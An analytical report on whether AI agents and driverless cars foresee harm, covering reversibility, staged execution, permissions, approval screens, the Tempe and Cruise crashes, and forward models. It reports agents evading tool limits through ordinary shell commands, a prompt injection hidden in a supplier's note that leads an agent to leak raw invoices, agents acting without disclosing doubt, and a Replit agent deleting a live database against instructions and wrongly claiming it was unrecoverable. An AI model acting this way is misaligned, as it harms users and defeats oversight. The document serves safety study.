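A software agent can sometimes undo what it has done. *Revisable by Design* (2026) observes that an agent can easily roll back its own working notes but can only partly reverse its effects on the world. For example, the agent that manages the delivery fleet can restore yesterday's speed settings, but it can't undo the injury if a robot broke someone's leg while running on today's settings.

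Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| Restorable | The agent can put everything back exactly as it was | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable | A further step leads to an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
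| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Nothing can undo the action or make up for it | Never act alone |

An action counts as restorable only if the agent has a full record of the earlier state, has the authority to write it back, and can be sure that no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

An action's class is easy to misjudge. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work every time, while a merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved the colleague's. When a colleague had saved a later change in the version-control program Git, the usual undo command removed that change from the history and left the agent's in place. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box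 in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not Safari. All three lost unsaved text in a richer editor.

Sufi also reviewed the project's own labels with the help of an AI system. Only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the originals, and 67 put the action in a more serious class. A rule such as "act freely if the action is reversible" is therefore hard to apply consistently, although one reviewer's opinion doesn't show which labels were wrong. *POLAR* (2026) is more cautious. It works out a specific series of recovery steps before the action so that somebody can inspect them, which is closer to the robot's checked fallback than a label is.

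An undo command can also make agents less careful. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, asked agents to do things such as cancel a customer's flight when a second customer had the same name. When they made the action reversible for 13 older models, those that had previously held back acted more often. Of the 12 that went ahead after the search had reported a second match, 11 told the user about the doubt in no more than half of those cases. Users who aren't told may not know that there is a mistake to undo.

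### Holding changes back and limiting permissions

Staged execution avoids much of this difficulty by keeping the agent's changes separate until somebody accepts them. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of programming agents misusing files. Of the cases where the reports showed whether recovery was possible, 40% involved permanent loss. The team then built a file system that holds back every change until the user approves it. After each command, the system also shows the agent which files changed and lets the agent return to an earlier state.

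A test of this design gave the programming agent Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a formatting tool that deleted documentation. The original files survived in all 11. In eight tasks the agent noticed the damage and undid it without help. In the other three it accepted the damage, though the user could still have rejected the changes. In one of those three, a deployment script deleted the source code and the agent took this for normal behaviour. The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, however, and in a larger project a user might easily overlook one bad deletion among hundreds of changes.

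On 112 routine tasks, the system needed an average of 0.4 decisions from the user per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and almost every task still succeeded. The system needs less foresight because the agent and the user can see what a command did instead of guessing what it will do.

A file system can't undo an email that has already been sent, and an agent can't unread a password. Zhong and colleagues therefore have the system ask for permission before the agent opens sensitive files. Similarly, the delivery company can't hold back a robot's movements until somebody has seen the result, but it can test a new speed setting on one robot in an empty yard before applying it to the other 39.

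Limited permissions, such as denying the fleet agent access to the payment system, need no foresight from the agent. But they fail if they block one method and leave another with the same effect. In 77 of the 290 reports, agents could use ordinary system commands to get around the limits on their built-in tools. For example, an agent barred from using the standard delete command can still delete a file with a line of Python. An admission list avoids that loophole by refusing everything not on it.

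People also tend to remove tight limits to get work done. One user switched off delete protection so that an agent could clear away duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Checking each action separately can miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. Every check passes because the agent is allowed to send files and the auditor is an approved recipient.

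### Asking a person before an irreversible step

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people notice such problems. They split 80 volunteers among four approval screen designs, and each volunteer judged six harmless and six harmful requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
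| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped. The benefit of the summary is less certain, because the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers with the summary and reviewers with the log each approved 7 of 30 harmful requests. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests.

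They also took about half a minute on each decision. At that rate, 100 requests a day would take 55 minutes, and few people spend that long. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

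Anthropic sells the product and was explaining why it had made the automated check the default. The testers were also working in an artificial environment where none of their own files were at risk, so they had less reason to be careful. But these facts do not easily explain the decline over a session, which suggests that each unnecessary request makes the next one less useful. Users reject 39% of the agent's overall plans, so they seem to give more thought to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

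Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite their history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

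Agents could save their users' attention by asking only when something is wrong, but they do not yet do this reliably. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one that it should refuse or query. The best model got both right in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents cancelled a flight before checking whether they could book another, and noticed the problem only afterwards. Newer models are now available. Recognising a problem may not be enough to make an agent stop. The agents in *SEAM* (2026), which operate a computer through its screen, identified 90–97% of harmful tasks when asked and given time to reason, but often went ahead when given the tasks to do.

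Better reasoning cannhelp an agent that lacks the decisive fact. Zhao and colleagues prove that if a search returns the same result whether one customer matches or two, an agent will act without asking equally often in both cases. Three of the newest models cancelled the booking in 93% to 100% of runs when the search results hid the second customer, and in no runs when the results showed that there were two.

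In a simulated shop, older models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations when a search listed the wrong customer first. Zhao and colleagues then changed the search to ask for the customer's street and return an account only if the street matched. With this change, the agents completed nearly as many tasks as when only one customer fit the search, provided the customer knew the street and gave it truthfully.

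## How well deployed agents foresee harm

Driverless cars provide the best public record of how well agents foresee harm outside a laboratory. They have to predict what people will do and act within a second or two, and American regulators require their operators to report crashes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compares its crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had 82% fewer injury crashes than average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

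| Crashes on surface streets | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,023 | about 182 |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |
| Injury, car and pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Injury, car and cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |

Waymo counts these crashes regardless of fault. For the human figures, it uses police records and mileage from the same counties, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. The method doesn't adjust for time of day, and the human average includes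 drunk and distracted drivers, so the results don't show how Waymo's cars compare with a sober, attentive driver.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes serious enough that an ordinary driver would have called the police. By that standard, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the cars had 4% more crashes than people. IIHS did its own analysis but depended on the companies for data, since they write the crash reports and Waymo supplies the mileage. Other companies don't publish their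 driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for them.

A low crash rate is only indirect evidence of good foresight. Software that keeps to the speed limit and can't be drunk or distracted by a phone would have fewer crashes than human drivers even if it predicted people no better than they do. The types of crash are slightly better evidence. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where a driver has to anticipate crossing traffic. The reduction was only 48% for rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of their remaining injury crashes. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS figures, reports that the cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into the back of them only 40% less often. These figures fit the argument of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that a car can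 avoid causing crashes but can't prevent everyone else from hitting it.

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because the company has driven too few miles on them. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). One car had also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic down (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

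The 82% figure is about other roads, so these incidents don't contradict it. Crash statistics also leave out cars that drive into a work zone without hitting anything. To foresee the danger, a car has to understand what a row of cones or a slow patrol car means. A car that treats the patrol car as another slow vehicle may predict its movements perfectly and still overtake it.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was dark, but the road was dry and had street lighting, and the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software did next.

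| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Nothing in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Driving along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
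| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It then had no evidence that she was moving across the road, so it used the new classification to predict her path. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because she was not at a crosswalk and, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design made no allowance for people who cross elsewhere.

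The car therefore had most of the information it needed and enough time to act on it. It was about 50 metres from the point of impact with 2.6 seconds left, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within Uber's limits on how hard it could brake. The fault was in its world model, so a faster processor would not have corrected its predictions.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent braking, and to give the software time to confirm the hazard or the human operator time to take over. The car covered about 19 metres in that second. The software then sounded an alarm and planned only a gentle slowdown, because its design did not allow hard braking that could make a collision less severe but not prevent it, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

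When the pause began, the car could no longer stop in time, but full braking at that moment would have reduced the impact speed to under 20 miles an hour if the brakes had taken effect at once. Uber's software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35 miles an hour. Removing the pause alone would have made little difference, so Uber later removed it and also let braking build up four times as fast.

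The last safeguard was the operator, who had been watching a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing one. The car also had an emergency braking system made by Volvo, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequency and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands.

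Uber changed its software to keep a record of where an object had been even when the object's label changed. The company then replayed the sensor data from the crash, and the new version recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber ran this simulation itself, on an accident its engineers had already studied. It shows that the sensors had recorded enough to prevent this death, but it shows little about what other kinds of behaviour the designers had left out.

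### San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the accident in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California regulators. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the report's timelines into one.

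| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk against the signal. The taxi predicts that she will be out of its lane in time and keeps accelerating. |
| −4.8 | The taxi's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 miles an hour. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
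| −0.25 | The taxi sends commands to brake and steer. |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 miles an hour. |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops. |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts moving again to pull over. |
| 5.8 | It detects a problem with its wheels and begins to stop. |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest. |

The taxi had predicted the woman's path and the Nissan's path, but it compared each only with its own and didn't check whether the two might collide with each other. Limited computing power doesn't explain this, because a computer can check all 190 pairs among 20 road users almost instantly. Predicting where a collision will throw somebody is much harder, but the taxi didn't need that prediction to slow down when somebody had just been hit in the next lane.

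Exponent concludes in its summary that the taxi might not have been able to avoid hitting the woman even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. Koopman cites a later page of the same report to show that braking when she landed in the lane would have avoided any contact. The arithmetic supports Koopman. At 18.4 miles an hour, a car that brakes as hard as Uber's software allowed needs 4.8 metres to stop. She was 6.6 metres away, which leaves about a fifth of a second for the brakes to respond. A machine could barely respond that quickly and a person could not, but a driver who began to slow when the Nissan hit her would have had over two seconds more.

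The harm after the impact was easier to prevent. The taxi's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, off to one side, so the software classified the impact as a side collision. The taxi was designed to stay where it was after a frontal collision with a person, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but because of a map error the software did not treat its position as acceptable. One of the cameras showed her legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them. The taxi stopped because resistance from her trapped body made a wheel spin, which the software registered as a fault in the taxi's own driving. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

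Pulling over was a fallback, and usually a sensible one. But the argument for fallbacks assumes that the robot's model of its surroundings is correct, and that assumption is least reliable in a collision. Koopman points out that the industry's term for the goal of such a manoeuvre, a "minimal risk condition", means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the least risky thing the car could do.

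The taxi also moved again too soon. It was stationary and had no passengers, so waiting for a person to look would have done little more than hold up traffic, but it started moving after a twentieth of a second. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, and one of them had seen the woman on the hood in a video. The software in Tempe had made the opposite mistake, waiting a full second when every metre mattered. Koopman argues that the taxi should have needed permission from its remote staff before moving again.

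Investigators found no broken sensor or software fault in either vehicle, so repairing parts or adding processors would not have prevented either accident. The designers of one car had left a person crossing outside a crosswalk out of its model of the world, and the designers of the other had left out a collision between two other road users.

### Whether software agents predict what their actions will do

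A software agent often has more time to plan than a self-driving car, because it does not have to react to sudden hazards on the road. Researchers disagree about whether language models can use that time to foresee consequences. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the debate over whether these models contain a world model. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2022 that models which generate text piece by piece lack one in principle. The survey finds evidence on both sides, but the studies it reviews are mostly about spatial tasks, and a model that can find a route through a maze may still fail to predict what a command will do to a company's files. Jindal and colleagues' tests of physical danger are more relevant, and in them even the best models often misjudged the effect of a proposed action.

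*Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) gives the example of a programming agent that writes and runs a database migration, a script that changes how a database is organised. The script may run without an error, and the harm may appear a step or two later. To prevent that harm, the agent needs what the paper calls a *forward model*, a world model that covers indirect effects.

Developers can get a forward model by prompting the language model to predict what will happen, or by training a separate model on records of what actions did. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model of the second type, which must predict what an agent will see from the task history and the agent's next action. It covers seven kinds of environment, including web search, software engineering and Android phones. In one example, an agent runs a Python script, and the model must infer from the array sizes that the computer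 will run out of memory. In another, the agent taps a button and the model predicts the next screen.

A model can correctly predict what an agent will see next and still fail to predict harm. On most Linux systems, the command that deletes a file prints nothing when it succeeds. A model could predict that empty response whether the file was a temporary copy or a company's only record of its customers. A forward model for safety has to predict what happens to the files, including those the agent never looks at.

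*Outcome-Aware Agents* examines whether knowledge of causes helps agents foresee harm. In a causal model, each fact about the system has its own rule, which depends on a few other facts. An action replaces one rule and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose a nightly program deletes the orders of every customer marked "inactive", and an agent plans to mark 500 customers inactive to tidy a mailing list. With a causal model, the agent can set those labels in the model, apply the remaining rules, and predict that the customers will lose their orders overnight. An agent that has learned only which results usually follow which actions may miss this if nobody has marked so many customers inactive at once.

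*Outcome-Aware Agents* criticises an earlier test of this idea in which the causal model learned an empty graph every time, meaning that it found no connections between the facts. To pass, the model only had to predict that a variable set to a value would have that value, which in the example means predicting that a customer marked inactive is inactive. The competing model, a standard neural network called a Transformer, failed because the unsafe values were outside the range it had trained on. The causal model's better result was therefore no evidence that it could predict an indirect harm.

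A good forward model doesn't help an agent that doesn't consult it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) describes tests in which agents could, at each step, act immediately or run a simulation first. Many tended not to simulate, even when it improved their foresight. The paper divides foresight into deciding what to ask about the future, interpreting the answer, and deciding when to act on it, so an agent with a perfect simulator can still fail at any of these.

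Designers could make the agent simulate every command, but when harms are rare, most warnings could be false. Suppose 1 command in 1,000 is destructive, and a forward model detects 90% of destructive commands and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless ones. Only about 1 warning in 57 would then be real. An agent or a person who learns that warnings are usually wrong will start to ignore them, much as Anthropic's testers approved more dangerous commands late in a session. The model is still useful if a warning only makes the agent take a backup first, which takes little time and doesn't require anyone to judge whether the warning is right.

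### Failing to foresee harm and acting anyway

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a programming agent made by Replit had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told the agent not to change anything. The agent told him the data could not be restored, but he restored it himself. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began keeping test databases separate from live ones.

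The agent failed to predict that the deletion could be undone, but this error was harmless because it was too pessimistic. It is harder to tell whether the agent foresaw the deletion itself. It later wrote that it had panicked, but a language model can produce a plausible confession from the conversation alone, whatever led to the action. To learn what an agent expected, someone has to record its prediction before it acts.

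The experiments described in the previous section make three situations easier to distinguish. When Zhao and colleagues hid the second customer of the same name, the agents lacked a fact they needed. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the agents that cancelled a flight too early could have checked first but failed to foresee the problem. The older models that went ahead after a search returned two matching customers had evidence of the danger but did not resolve it before acting.

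The agents in *SEAM* are harder to classify, because they often carried out the kinds of tasks they could identify as harmful when asked. They may have foreseen the harm and ignored it, or they may not have considered whether the task was harmful until asked. In the second case, they would be like a person who can explain why texting while driving is dangerous but may not think of the danger when the phone buzzes.

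The right remedy depends on why the agent causes harm. A better search result helps an agent that lacks a fact, and a forward model helps one that has the facts but doesn't work out what follows. Neither helps an agent that expects harm and proceeds anyway. That agent needs different training or a barrier it can't get past. Seeing the harm may not stop an agent, since the one that Zhong and colleagues tested sometimes accepted damage that their file system had just shown it.

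### What accident rates reveal about rare disasters

Waymo's record is strong evidence about common accidents. Its cars had three serious crashes, when about 58 would be expected if they were as dangerous as human drivers. Chance could not plausibly explain that difference. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone.

A clean record proves little about rare disasters. If a certain kind of disaster happens on average once every *m* miles, the chance of driving *N* miles without one is e<sup>−*N*/*m*</sup>. That chance falls below 5% once *N* exceeds about three times *m*. So 271 million miles without such a disaster would show, with 95% confidence, only that it happens less than once every 90 million miles. A fleet that drives five million miles a week covers 90 million miles in 18 weeks.

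The accidents above were hard to predict from the two companies' earlier records. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle had struck the test car in 33 of them, and in none had the test car hit a person. Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. But the companies' cars had met few people crossing in the dark with a bicycle, and none whom another car had just thrown into their lane, so this driving hardly tested the parts of the software that failed.

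The software also changes. Waymo combines all versions in one figure because splitting the miles among them would leave too few for each. This is reasonable for measuring the overall effect on road safety, but a new version could have a serious fault that didn't show up in the miles driven by older ones.

An average accident rate is least informative when many agents can fail together. Suppose the delivery company updates all 40 of its robots every week, and each update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending the whole fleet into the road. The company has a 59% chance of going ten years without such an event, and its accident rate would look excellent throughout. Human drivers also share many weaknesses, but they don't all acquire a new one at the same time.

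Even the ordinary rate of harm is unknown for software agents. The public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected show what kinds of harm occur but not how often, because nobody knows how many accidents went unreported or how many tasks agents completed without damage in the same period.

Simulation can partly make up for the lack of data on rare events. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about deaths, which Waymo's own mileage can't yet provide. But such a test can include only accidents that have already happened or that somebody has thought of, and before October 2023 some of Cruise's own staff would have found the San Francisco accident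 hard to take seriously. Koopman recounts that when they were asked afterwards about tracking a pedestrian through such a collision, they called it "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".
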